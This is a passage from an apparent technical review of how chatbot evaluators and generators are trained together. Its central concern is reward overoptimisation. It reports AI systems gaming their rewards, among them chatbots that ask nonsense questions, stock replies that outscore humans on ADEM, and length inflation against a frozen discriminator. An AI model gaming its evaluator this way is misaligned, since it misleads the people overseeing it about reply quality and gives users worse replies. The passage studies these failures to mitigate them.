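| 8 billion | Before training | 68.0% | 72.9 |
| 8 billion | Direct | 76.3% | 74.7 |
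| 8 billion | PrefMind | 72.8% | 76.4 |

PrefMind improved both the judging and the writing of replies at every model size. At four and eight billion parameters, models trained with it also wrote better replies than those trained with any rival method tested. The best rival scores were 72.0 at four billion and 74.7 at eight billion. At two billion, GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did better than PrefMind, with a score of 61.3.

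Models that judged replies more accurately did not reliably write better ones. At eight billion parameters, the direct version judged more accurately than PrefMind but wrote worse replies. At four billion, models trained with GRPO and with PPO, another standard method, also judged more accurately than PrefMind, but their writing improved less. Zou and colleagues suggest that understanding the reasons behind a preference matters more than picking the right reply. They do not measure that understanding separately, and the discussion did not always help, since the Critic's second choices were less accurate than its first.

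Zou and colleagues did not train a version of PrefMind whose Generator earns the writing reward but gets no practice at judging. Without that comparison, the improvement in writing could come entirely from the Critic's verdicts on the rewritten replies. When they lowered β from 0.75 to 0.5, which gives judging more weight, the Generator's judging accuracy rose by 1.5 points, but its writing improved less than it had at 0.75.

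In another ablation, Zou and colleagues had one four-billion-parameter model play both roles, with a different prompt for each. It judged about as well as the pair's Generator (72.5 against 72.7 per cent) and slightly worse than the Critic (74.8 against 76.9), but its writing score rose by only 0.42 points, compared with 2.43 for the pair. Learning to judge probably didn't hold it back, because the Generator in the pair also learns to judge. The gap may instead arise because the pair has twice as many weights in total, or because the single model also has to judge whether its own rewritten replies deserve a reward.

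Removing the queue of failed cases lowered both the Critic's accuracy and how much the writing improved. With the queue, 21 to 35 per cent of repeated attempts passed. All these results come from assistants that answer questions about images, so they are only indirect evidence about chit-chat.

### From writing to judging

*RADE* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tests more directly, and in dialogue, whether learning to write replies improves the judging of them. Its evaluator takes a conversation, a reference reply and a candidate reply, and predicts a score for each reply. While it learns to score, a second part of the model is trained to write the reference reply from the conversation alone. Both tasks use the same encoder, the part of the network that processes the input text. The idea is that learning what people might say next will make the evaluator less likely to penalise a good reply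 for differing from the reference.

Forty annotators rated replies from seven chatbots, covering about 10,000 conversations in three datasets. Shi and colleagues added the writing loss to the scoring losses without weights, as in Diamante, and then trained a version without it:

| Dataset | Correlation with human scores, with writing loss | Without writing loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chit-chat from Twitter | 0.601 | 0.451 |
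| Empathetic conversations | 0.863 | 0.751 |
| PersonaChat | 0.470 | 0.387 |

The writing loss improved the evaluator on all three datasets, and removing it hurt more than removing the loss that trains the evaluator to rank replies correctly. In these tests, the evaluator had a reference reply, which a reranker in a live chat would not have, so the benefit there might be larger or smaller.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, found a similar benefit without reference replies. The new output layer that turns a language model into an evaluator starts from random weights, and Yang and colleagues argue that training it distorts what the rest of the network has already learned. They therefore kept the original output layer beside the new one and continued to train it on text:

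$$L = (1-\alpha)L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha L_{\text{text}}$$

Here $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss, and α is the weight of the text loss. The simplest version of the text loss, which also worked most consistently, raises the probability of the preferred reply in each preference pair and needs no other data.

With a two-billion-parameter model, the text loss made the evaluator more accurate on pairs from the training source and especially on unfamiliar ones:

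| Test pairs | 400,000 training pairs, no text loss | 400,000, with text loss | 40,000, no text loss | 40,000, with text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 72.1% | 73.2% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| HHH-Alignment (unfamiliar) | 73.4% | 79.8% | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| MT-Bench (unfamiliar) | 71.2% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 73.0% |

On both unfamiliar tests, an evaluator trained with the text loss on 40,000 pairs beat one trained without it on ten times as much data. With 40,000 pairs and a larger model, accuracy rose from 89.7 to 96.7 per cent on ordinary chat, but only from 50.7 to 52.4 per cent on difficult chat.

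The evaluator trained with the text loss also seems to be more useful for reranking than the ordinary one. Yang and colleagues sampled up to 405 replies per prompt and used another reward model instead of human raters to score the ones each evaluator chose. With the larger model, the replies chosen by the evaluator with the text loss scored about 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary evaluator.

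The network in Yang and colleagues' experiments could already write, and the text loss mainly stopped it from losing that ability. It would therefore be a stretch to say that these evaluators judged better because they had learned to write better. The network did have to change to learn preferences, since freezing it gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests with 400,000 pairs, but it judged better when it also had to remain able to write.

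Training a model only to write can make it worse at judging. Wang, Li and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had trained to answer questions about images. On the two judging tests, all four averaged lower than the model they started from, at 32.3 to 59.8 per cent compared with 61.3. Shi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained their evaluators on judging throughout, which is presumably why training on writing helped those evaluators.

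### When a model disagrees with its own answers

A language model may write an answer and then reject it. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) describes a basic test for this. A model writes something, such as a funnier version of a sentence, and is then asked whether the new version is funnier. If it answers "yes", it is consistent. A model that always answers "yes" would pass, so the paper adds randomness to one of the two steps.

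*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test, which includes answers that the model would rarely write. It compares how likely the model is to write each candidate answer with how likely it is to call that answer correct. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, answers yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but is relatively unlikely to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". Its most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", yet it answers no when asked whether olives are fruit. The correlation between the two scores was 0.76 for category questions like these and 0.58 for synonyms in context. Among correct answers only, it fell to 0.55 and 0.33.

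Teaching the model both skills with outside labels did not fix the mismatch between its writing and its judging. Rodriguez and colleagues fine-tuned it both to write correct answers and to answer "yes" when judging them. The correlation between its writing probabilities and its verdicts rose to 0.87 for categories, but among correct answers it fell from 0.55 to 0.40, and for synonyms it hardly changed. Training the model's verdicts to rank answers in the same order as its writing probabilities brought the two much closer together, but on synonyms it reduced one measure of writing accuracy from 77.7 to 51.1 per cent.

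Some of the disagreement is harmless. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that a model's probability of writing an answer also depends on how common the answer is. In one experiment, correcting for this without training recovered most of the agreement, giving a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.75 after training. A good chit-chat evaluator should likewise disagree with the generator about "That's nice.", which is probable mainly because people say it often.

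### How the two losses can conflict

When two losses train the same weights, each has a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would increase that loss fastest. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction of the combined gradient. Let $g_W$ be the gradient of the writing loss, $g_J$ that of the judging loss, α the weight on writing and η the size of the step. The writing loss then changes by about

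$$\Delta L_W \approx -\eta\left[\alpha\lVert g_W\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)\,g_W\cdot g_J\right]$$

The first term in the brackets always reduces the writing loss. The second also reduces it if the dot product $g_W\cdot g_J$ is positive, meaning that the gradients point in broadly similar directions, so learning to judge improves the writing. If the dot product is negative, the gradients conflict and learning to judge makes the writing worse. The same applies to the judging loss with the roles swapped.

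Take a network with only two shared weights, where $g_W = (2, 0)$ and $g_J = (-1, 1)$, so that the dot product is −2:

| Weight on writing (α) | Change in writing loss | Change in judging loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.8η | −1.2η |
| 0.4 | −0.4η | −0.4η |
| 0.75 | −2.5η | +1.0η |

Both losses fall only if α is between one-third and one-half. The gradients change during training, so a weight that works early may not work later. Doubling the length of $g_J$ has the same effect as doubling its weight, so Diamante's unweighted sum favours whichever loss has the larger gradient.

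PrefMind's results with different values of β and the slightly worse text prediction that Arora and colleagues saw with DIRECTOR are consistent with a conflict between learning to judge and learning to write, but neither proves one. A lower β also makes PrefMind's Generator learn less from each attempt at writing, which could limit its improvement even if the gradients never conflicted. Yang and colleagues' results show that a writing loss can help judging, perhaps because both losses used the same preferred replies.

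Diamante's likelihood loss closely resembles that text loss, since both train the network to write the preferred reply. Diamante's dataset is also small, with about 80,000 training replies, and Yang and colleagues saw larger gains on small datasets. Learning to write replies therefore probably makes Diamante's preference score more accurate. Lu and colleagues could test this by training a version on the preference loss alone and checking whether it still ranks the annotator's reply first 54.4 per cent of the time.

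There is less reason to think that Diamante's preference loss improves its writing. The models that wrote better after learning to judge had all been trained to write critiques or reasoning before choosing. Diamante's evaluator only outputs a number, so the preference loss doesn't train the generator to explain a judgment in words.

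## How can a generator game its evaluator?

An evaluator predicts which replies people would prefer, and some of its predictions are wrong. Choosing the reply with the highest score therefore favours replies that the evaluator overrates as well as good ones. The more strongly a system optimises for high scores, the more these errors affect its replies. Diamante optimises only lightly, by picking the highest-scoring of 20 candidates. Reinforcement learning can optimise much more strongly, and without constraints it has produced chatbots that earn rewards with barely intelligible replies.

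### Why selection finds the evaluator's mistakes

A reply's score is its real quality, meaning how much people would like it, plus the evaluator's error. In the dog conversation, the curious reply might have a quality of 2.0 and a score of 2.0, while the gushing reply has a quality of 1.1 and a score of 2.3. The evaluator may be right on average, but the gushing reply scores higher because the evaluator overrates it by 1.2.

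Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much of a high score is real in a simple case. If quality *q* and error *e* are independent and normally distributed, the share of a reply's lead over the average that reflects quality is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q)+\text{Var}(e)}$$

If both vary equally, half of any lead is real. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, picking the highest-scoring reply gives these averages:

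| Replies sampled | Score of the chosen reply | Its quality | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The chosen reply's error grows with the number of candidates, even though the evaluator stays the same. The reply's quality also improves, so in this simple case choosing from more candidates never makes the replies worse.

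Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates makes replies worse when the evaluator's largest errors fall on unusual replies. Suppose one sampled reply in 1,000 is a string of compliments and exclamation marks that the evaluator scores above everything else. The chance that such a reply is sampled and chosen is 2 per cent with 20 candidates, 63 per cent with 1,000 and 99 per cent with 5,000.

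Gao, Schulman and Hilton expect errors of this kind to cause most of the decline they measured. In their example, an evaluator's training data contains only cases where the longer answer is better, so it learns that longer is always better and has no data to correct this for answers longer than any it has seen. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add that a single score compresses many qualities, so very different replies can receive the same score. If empty praise scores as high as a thoughtful question and is easier to produce, training will tend to shift the generator towards praise.

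### Three levels of pressure

Reranking is the least risky way to use the evaluator's score, because a flaw in the evaluator can only change which of the generator's own replies the user sees.

In retraining on filtered samples, engineers sample many replies, keep the ones that score highest and train the generator to imitate them, as Meta did with its language model Llama 2. If a generator learned to write exactly like the best of 20 of its own replies, then after a second round with the same evaluator it would match the best of 400 replies from the original generator, and after a third, the best of 8,000. Real generators imitate less perfectly, but errors can still build up from round to round. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, one round of this retraining lowered people's final ratings of BlenderBot 2, though gaming may not have been the cause.

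Reinforcement learning on the evaluator's score puts the most optimization pressure on the generator, because each update builds on the last. A pattern that earns slightly more reward becomes more common in the next batch of replies, where it is rewarded again. The generator can end up writing replies that the original generator would almost never have produced in 20 samples.

### How far best-of-*n* moves the replies

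The KL divergence between the chosen replies and the generator's ordinary ones measures how far reranking shifts the output. Assume that no two replies get the same score, and let *u* be the share of the generator's replies that score no higher than a given one. Best-of-*n* makes that reply about $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the chosen replies gives

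$$\text{KL}_n = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For Diamante's 20 candidates, this is 2.996 − 0.950, or about 2.05 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The top-scoring reply becomes 20 times as likely, and a reply in the middle of the ranking becomes about 26,000 times less likely.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely replies. However many samples it draws, reranking can at most return the better reply every time, a shift of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 2.05 nats for 20 samples and keeps growing with more samples.

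The difference matters when a generator often repeats itself, as chit-chat generators tend to do with stock replies. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the shift by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where δ is the probability of the generator's most likely reply. With 20 candidates, the overstatement is below 0.008 nats if that probability is one in 100,000, but if it is one in 100, the bound is 7.6 nats, which is too loose to be informative.

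When an evaluator picks the best of *n* replies, that reply beats a single fresh reply on the evaluator's own score at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or about 95 per cent for 20 candidates. Random scores would give the same figure, so a system's high win rate on its own evaluator is no evidence that people like its replies.

Diamante therefore applies only mild selection pressure. Reranking 20 candidates can make a reply at most 20 times as likely, and since the generator never learns from the evaluator's scores, errors in those scores cannot build up in the generator's weights. But reranking happens at every turn. If the evaluator scores replies with exclamation marks slightly too high, it favours them throughout a long chat, and each selected reply becomes part of the conversation that the next 20 candidates respond to.

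### What happens as the pressure rises

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges is expensive because it takes thousands of judgements at many levels of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a reward model with six billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of replies to written instructions. They trained smaller evaluators, with between three million and three billion parameters, on most of these labels, then optimised a generator against each one. They treated the large model's score as the truth, so they could see when a rising score from a smaller evaluator stopped meaning better replies.

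In both reranking and reinforcement learning, true quality rose at first and later fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, the gain in true quality followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between evaluators. Roughly, α reflects how quickly quality improves at the start, and β how strongly the evaluator's errors reduce it. On the best-of-*n* curve, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. On the reinforcement-learning curve, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

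Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-*n* curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. The curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. Diamante's 2.05 nats is near the low end of that range, but the position of the peak depends on the evaluator, so their curves can't show exactly how much further Diamante could optimize before reaching its own peak.

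Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than reranking for the same improvement, so equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimization pressure in the two methods. At equal evaluator scores, reinforcement learning started with the larger error but reached a higher peak in true quality. Strong pressure can therefore be worthwhile if training stops before true quality falls.

Evaluators were harder to game when they were larger or had more training data, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The size of the generator mattered less. Generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best quality at almost the same distance and had nearly the same gap between score and true quality. These results slightly favour sharing a network, since Diamante's evaluator gets the full 11 billion parameters of PLATO-XL without a second model.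 But Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested only separate evaluators.

A generator can learn the wrong things from human preferences even without a separate evaluator. Direct alignment algorithms train the generator on a fixed set of preference pairs, with no reward model to score its new replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality and found that these methods also overoptimise, along much the same curve as reinforcement learning.

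### Fooling an evaluator of chit-chat

ADEM, an evaluator trained on human marks for replies on Twitter, shows how large an evaluator's errors can be. It turns the conversation, a human reference reply and the candidate reply into lists of numbers, or vectors, *c*, *r* and *y*, and computes

$$s = \frac{c^\top A\,y + r^\top B\,y - a}{b}$$

where *A* and *B* are learned tables of weights and *a* and *b* are constants. For a given conversation and reference, the score is linear in *y*. Moving the candidate's vector in one particular direction therefore raises the score without limit, however unlike a real reply it becomes.

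Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, tested it on Twitter conversations whose human replies had average marks of at least four out of five. They altered these replies or swapped them for a stock phrase:

| Reply | Average ADEM score | How often it beat the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original human reply | 2.75 | – |
| Same reply with the words in reverse order | 2.75 | 48.7% |
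| Same reply without punctuation | 2.85 | 64.4% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 86.9% |

A chatbot that answered every message with "fantastic! how are you?" would thus get higher ADEM scores than real people. Its lead of 0.43 is larger than the standard deviation of the scores for the human replies, which was 0.34. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), which introduced ADEM, attributes similarly cautious scores to the training loss. Squared error heavily penalizes extreme scores that are badly wrong, so ADEM learned to stay near the average. When most scores are close together, a small quirk in the scoring can decide which reply scores highest.

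Sai and colleagues also searched 470,000 tweets for the one that ADEM would score highest as a reply in each conversation. ADEM gave these tweets an average score of 3.93, well above the real replies. When people rated 250 of ADEM's top-scoring tweets, the average was 1.9 out of five. In a conversation with someone getting over a cold, ADEM scored a tweet about where to get something autographed higher than "colds are no good ,hope it clears away soon."

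This search was a much harsher test than picking from 20 candidates, and most of the tweets had nothing to do with the conversation. Diamante trains its evaluator to rank random replies last, which gives it direct practice at separating relevant replies from irrelevant ones. The stock phrase is more worrying because a generator trained with reinforcement learning could easily find it and learn to use it with everyone.

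ADEM also did badly with chatbots whose replies were left out of its training data. Its scores had a correlation with human scores of only 0.03 for one such chatbot and 0.19 for another. These correlations may be low partly because replies from a single chatbot vary less in quality. A generator in training may cause a similar problem, because it moves away from the replies that its evaluator has seen.

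### Chatbots that exploited their rewards

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* describes gaming by chatbots that people talked to. The rewards came from signs that a conversation was going well. Four of these signs depended mainly on the user: positive sentiment, longer conversations, laughter (counted as the number of "ha"s) and similarity in meaning between the user's message and the reply. The fifth was the chatbot asking questions, which it could do whether or not the user was enjoying the chat.

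The chatbots learned from 14,232 recorded exchanges and could not try out new replies during training. The network had to estimate the future reward of each possible next word, including words for which the recordings provided little evidence. Choosing the highest of 20,000 uncertain estimates favours words whose reward is overestimated, for the same reason that choosing the highest-scoring reply favours replies that the evaluator overrates.

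Without a drift penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and used the maximum of 30 tokens each time. One reply began "where did you say to me?..." Human raters marked the chatbots from 1 to 7 after talking to them:

| Rewarded for | Restraint | Quality | Fluency | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signals | None | 1.87 | 2.36 | 1.91 |
| All signals | Lowest of several estimates | 1.85 | 2.46 | 1.98 |
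| All signals | Drift penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 | 2.38 |
| Questions only | Drift penalty and lowest estimate | 2.29 | 4.31 | 2.20 |

A chatbot rewarded only for asking questions did about as well as one rewarded for everything, and was more fluent, although the margins of error are 0.3 to 0.5 points, so small differences mean little. The reward for questions encouraged nonsense unless it was combined with the penalty, which made the chatbot ask its questions in plausible English. People seem not to have minded these questions.

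The penalty prevented a collapse, and the penalised chatbots drew more of the rewarded reactions from users. However, they did not get better quality ratings than the model they started from. The researchers suspect that their rewards left out much of what makes a good conversation.

*Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* repeated the work with 45,179 exchanges and 80 new raters. The penalised method again beat existing ways of learning from recorded data. Its chatbot still sometimes produced odd replies, such as "so, i'm so excited, and i'm so excited to meet new people."

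### How much preference data can support

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used more recent models to measure how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support before overoptimisation sets in. They took 1,000 real opening messages from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and generated 600 replies to each with a small Qwen model. A reward model with 70 billion parameters chose between pairs of replies in place of people. They then trained evaluators with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these choices.

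For each evaluator, they tried best-of-*n* with up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new messages and recorded the highest true quality reached. This peak rose with the amount of data, but more and more slowly. For the smallest evaluator, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$, where *M* is the number of choices, explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0 per cent for a curve based on $\log M$ and 57.1 per cent for a straight line in *M*. The exact shape is therefore uncertain, but the diminishing returns are clear. The pattern held when random noise flipped about a third of the labels.

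Their theory gives a limit on the gain from any method:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of reply quality, *K* is the KL divergence from the starting generator, and *p* is the share of all possible replies that would suit the current conversation. The smaller of *K* and the logarithm sets the limit. Diamante's *K* of 2.05 nats would, on its own, allow a gain of up to 2.02 standard deviations. A perfect evaluator choosing from 20 replies with normally distributed quality would gain 1.87, so the bound is fairly tight.

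The data would set a lower limit only if fewer than about seven replies in the preference data suited the conversation. This seems unlikely for ordinary topics, given the size of Diamante's dataset, which is another reason to think 20 candidates is a cautious choice. But this is a rough guide at best, because the theory treats replies as separate items with nothing in common.

The experiments don't cover long conversations or chit-chat in particular, and no humans judged the replies. Aouad and colleagues approximated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring replies in a fixed pool, without training a generator. A trained generator could find overrated replies that were not in the pool, so the quality of its replies might peak sooner.

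### What the restraints achieve

Engineers can limit gaming without changing the evaluator during training. The usual methods are a drift penalty, early stopping and an ensemble of evaluators.

The drift penalty kept the chatbots that learned from recorded conversations from failing, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it brought no measurable gain in true quality at a given distance from the starting generator. It only made training settle closer to the starting generator, much as stopping early would. At the same distance, the evaluator's score was higher with the penalty than without it, so the gap between the score and true quality was larger.

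The two experiments differ enough to explain this. The chatbots learned from a small, fixed set of conversations and quickly drifted into broken English, so almost anything that kept them close to normal language would have helped. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a training method that already limits the size of each update, and they warn that their result may depend on their settings. In both cases, the penalty limits how far the generator can exploit the evaluator's mistakes but does not correct them.

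Early stopping works if a team training a chatbot can tell when to stop. They can't tell from the evaluator's score, because in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments it kept rising after true quality had begun to fall. Instead, they would have to pause training at intervals, have people judge some replies, and compare the results with the previous round's. This costs money, but far less than labelling enough data to train a new evaluator.

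An ensemble is a set of evaluators trained separately, for example from different random starting weights. The system can use the lowest of their scores for each reply, so a reply gets a high score only if every evaluator gives it one. Suppose three evaluators give the gushing reply 2.3, 1.2 and 1.5 and the curious reply 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. The first evaluator alone would pick the gushing reply, but the lowest scores are 1.2 and 1.8, so the ensemble picks the curious one.

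Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) state in the title of one of these studies that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The chatbot study tested a related method that needs less compute, which ran one network several times with different parts switched off and used the lowest estimate of future reward. This made no clear difference on its own, as the second row of the ratings table shows.

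The members of an ensemble can still make the same mistake, especially if they all learned from the same raters' choices. Evaluators trained on different kinds of evidence should share fewer mistakes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot in public use whose reward combines a preference model with models that predict users' behaviour, partly to limit overfitting.

Correcting for length alone looks less promising. In the study of direct alignment algorithms, it did not fix overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

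## Does updating the evaluator during training stop the gaming?

Drift penalties, early stopping and ensembles all rely on evaluators that stay fixed while the generator trains. Engineers can instead keep training the evaluator on the generator's newest replies, so that it learns to penalize new tricks soon after they appear. In two recent experiments, one on general chat prompts and one on maths, this prevented gaming that did serious damage when the evaluator was frozen. But the new replies need labels, and good labels are hard to get for chit-chat.

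### Training a chatbot to pass for a person

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, changed what the evaluator judges so that they could label its training data without human annotation. Their evaluator is a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a person rather than a machine wrote a reply. The program records where each reply came from, and that source is the label. The generator receives the discriminator's estimate as its reward, so it learns to write replies that pass as human while the discriminator learns to detect them. Researchers had already trained image generators this way, in generative adversarial networks.

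Li and colleagues first trained both networks in advance, the generator on film subtitles and the discriminator on a mixture of real and generated replies. They then repeated a loop:

1. The generator samples a reply to a passage from the subtitles. The discriminator learns from this reply, labelled as machine-written, and from the real next line, labelled as human. The program does this five times.
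2. The generator samples another reply, and the discriminator scores it.
3. The generator's weights change to make the reply more probable if it scored better than expected, and less probable if it scored worse.
4. The generator also takes an ordinary likelihood step on the real next line.

The third step is a policy-gradient update. If $Q(c, \hat y)$ is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the sampled reply $\hat y$ in conversation $c$, the weights move in the direction

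$$\big(Q(c,\hat y) - b(c)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid c)$$

where $b(c)$ is the expected reward, which another network predicts.

A single reward for the whole reply doesn't distinguish good tokens from bad ones. Suppose someone asks the chatbot its name, and it writes "I don't know" where the real answer was "I am John". The low reward counts against "I" as much as against "know", even though the real answer also begins with "I". Li and colleagues therefore gave each token its own reward. The generator completes the reply five times from that token onwards, and the average score becomes the token's reward. A 20-token reply needs 100 completions. They also tried training the discriminator to score unfinished replies directly, which was much faster but made the discriminator less accurate.

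The likelihood step, called teacher forcing, keeps the training stable. Without it, the generator broke down after a few hours. If a bad update makes the replies obviously artificial, the discriminator rejects nearly all of them. The low rewards mark these replies as bad but give no example of a good one, and the generator has almost no chance of sampling one by luck. Teacher forcing provides an example by training the generator on the real next line.

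Three judges compared the chatbot's output with that of an earlier system, which reranked replies partly by how well each one predicted the message before it. On single replies, they preferred the adversarially trained chatbot 62 per cent of the time and the earlier system 18 per cent, with 20 per cent ties. On three-turn self-chats, they preferred the adversarially trained chatbot 72 per cent of the time and the earlier system 10 per cent, with 18 per cent ties.

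These margins are large, but the test did not include a generator trained against a frozen discriminator, so we can't tell how much the updating contributed. The same method brought no clear improvement in early machine translation experiments. Li and colleagues suspect that it helps most when many outputs are acceptable and the generator's text is still far from human text, both of which were true of chit-chat in 2017.

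### Passing for human is not the same as being liked

People write many replies that others don't enjoy reading, such as "That's nice" to someone whose dog is frightened. A discriminator has no basis for rejecting such a reply unless the generator overuses it.

The discriminator's score also depends on the generator's habits. Let $p_h$ be the probability that a person gives a certain reply and $p_g$ the probability that the generator does. A perfect discriminator that sees equal numbers of human and generated replies returns

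$$Q = \frac{p_h}{p_h + p_g}$$

Suppose people answer the dog message with a curious question 20 per cent of the time and gush 5 per cent of the time, while the generator asks the question 40 per cent of the time and gushes 1 per cent of the time. The curious question scores 0.33 and the gushing reply 0.83. Training therefore pushes the generator towards gushing, even if most dog owners would prefer the question. This is the right correction for a generator that is supposed to imitate people, but the scores don't measure which reply is better. If the generator matched people exactly, every reply would score 0.5.

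Li and colleagues' own measurements show the difference. They trained a separate evaluator to spot machine-written replies and counted how often each system got past it. They also checked how easily an evaluator could distinguish the system's replies from human lines picked at random:

| System | Passed for human | Distinguished from random human lines |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood loss, most probable token each time | 4.9% | 94.5% |
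| Earlier reranking system | 7.3% | 95.3% |
| Adversarial training, one reward per reply | 8.0% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial training, one reward per token | 9.8% | 95.2% |
| Likelihood loss, random sampling | 37.2% | 67.9% |

The evaluator mistook randomly sampled replies for human ones far more often than replies from any other system, even though the sampled replies included "objects pick objects up objects objects". The last column helps explain this. Sampled replies often resembled human lines from other conversations, and the evaluator had trouble with both kinds of reply. It mistook replies from the chatbot trained adversarially with a reward per token for human ones only 2.5 points more often than replies from the reranking system, although the judges clearly preferred the adversarially trained chatbot.

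Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, studied what a discriminator learns while deliberately keeping the generator fixed. Their generator was similar to the model behind Smart Reply, a Google feature that suggests answers to emails. The discriminator identified the source of a reply 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It relied heavily on length and gave higher scores to long replies, even incoherent ones. Among replies of equal length, it ranked "Ya" above "Yes" and never put "Thank you" near the top. Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that a generator better at fooling the discriminator would also get better ratings from people.

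These preferences reflect the generator's tendency to write too many short, stock replies, which made a long or unusual reply more likely to be human. If the discriminator were used as a fixed reward, the generator could easily game it by writing longer replies. If the discriminator kept training, its training data would soon include long replies from the generator too, and length would no longer be a sign of human writing.

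### A frozen and an updated discriminator on the same prompts

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, ran this comparison with modern language models. They trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to imitate GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI chatbot, on 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The discriminator started as a copy of the generator with an added output layer for the score. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss to score GPT-5-Chat's reply above the generator's. For each prompt, the generator wrote eight replies, and training made those with above-average scores more probable.

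In the frozen version, the generator first learned to imitate GPT-5-Chat's replies in one pass through the data. The discriminator then learned over two passes to recognise that generator's replies, and stayed fixed after that. In the updated version, the two networks trained at the same time in the first pass, then against each other for two more.

With the frozen discriminator, the generator was gaming its reward after about 300 steps and wrote replies of up to 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's replies to the test prompts averaged 329. With the updated discriminator, Chi and colleagues saw no sign of gaming throughout a run with roughly 1,600 steps of competition. This is the most direct evidence that updating the evaluator helps in chat, although no human raters compared the two versions' replies.

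The updated discriminator did not keep length fully under control, however. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, compared each reply with a reference answer of its own, on a scale where 50 means equally good. The results for the largest model on the main test set were:

| Model | Average length in tokens | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 329 | 51.7 |
| 14-billion-parameter model before training | 322 | 50.0 |
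| After imitation only | 319 | 50.6 |
| After training with the updated discriminator | 439 | 52.1 |

The trained model's replies were a third longer than those of GPT-5-Chat, the chatbot it was supposed to imitate, and GPT-4o scored them higher. The model may have combined GPT-5-Chat's style with strengths of its own, or GPT-4o may give longer replies higher scores. For each model, Chi and colleagues reported the saved version with the best GPT-4o score among those whose replies were an acceptable length. That choice would hide some length gaming if it occurred at other points in the run.

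People also compared the adversarially trained models with the original models and with those trained by imitation only. In almost all of these comparisons, they preferred the adversarially trained model more than half the time and the other model less than 30 per cent of the time. The improvement is therefore not just an artefact of using GPT-4o as the judge. But most of the prompts were probably requests for help, where a thorough answer is welcome, whereas a 439-token reply would be too long for a casual remark about a dog.

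### Labels from a rule

*Cooper* takes its labels from a program that checks the answers to maths problems. The program rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects many right ones because it can't always find the answer in an unusual layout. In a test, it accepted 345 of the 549 correct answers and only 15 wrong ones. Using it to score the generator would therefore penalise many right answers, but the answers it accepts are a good source of positive examples.

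The generator writes 16 answers to each problem. A reward model scores them using a reference answer, and the generator learns from the scores. The program then picks one answer that passed its check, and a language model rewrites it to end in a wrong result. The reward model learns to score the original above the altered copy, using the Bradley–Terry loss. If no answer passes the check, the reward model skips that problem.

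With Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, the average accuracy on five maths tests was:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 24.8% |
| Checking program alone | 42.2% |
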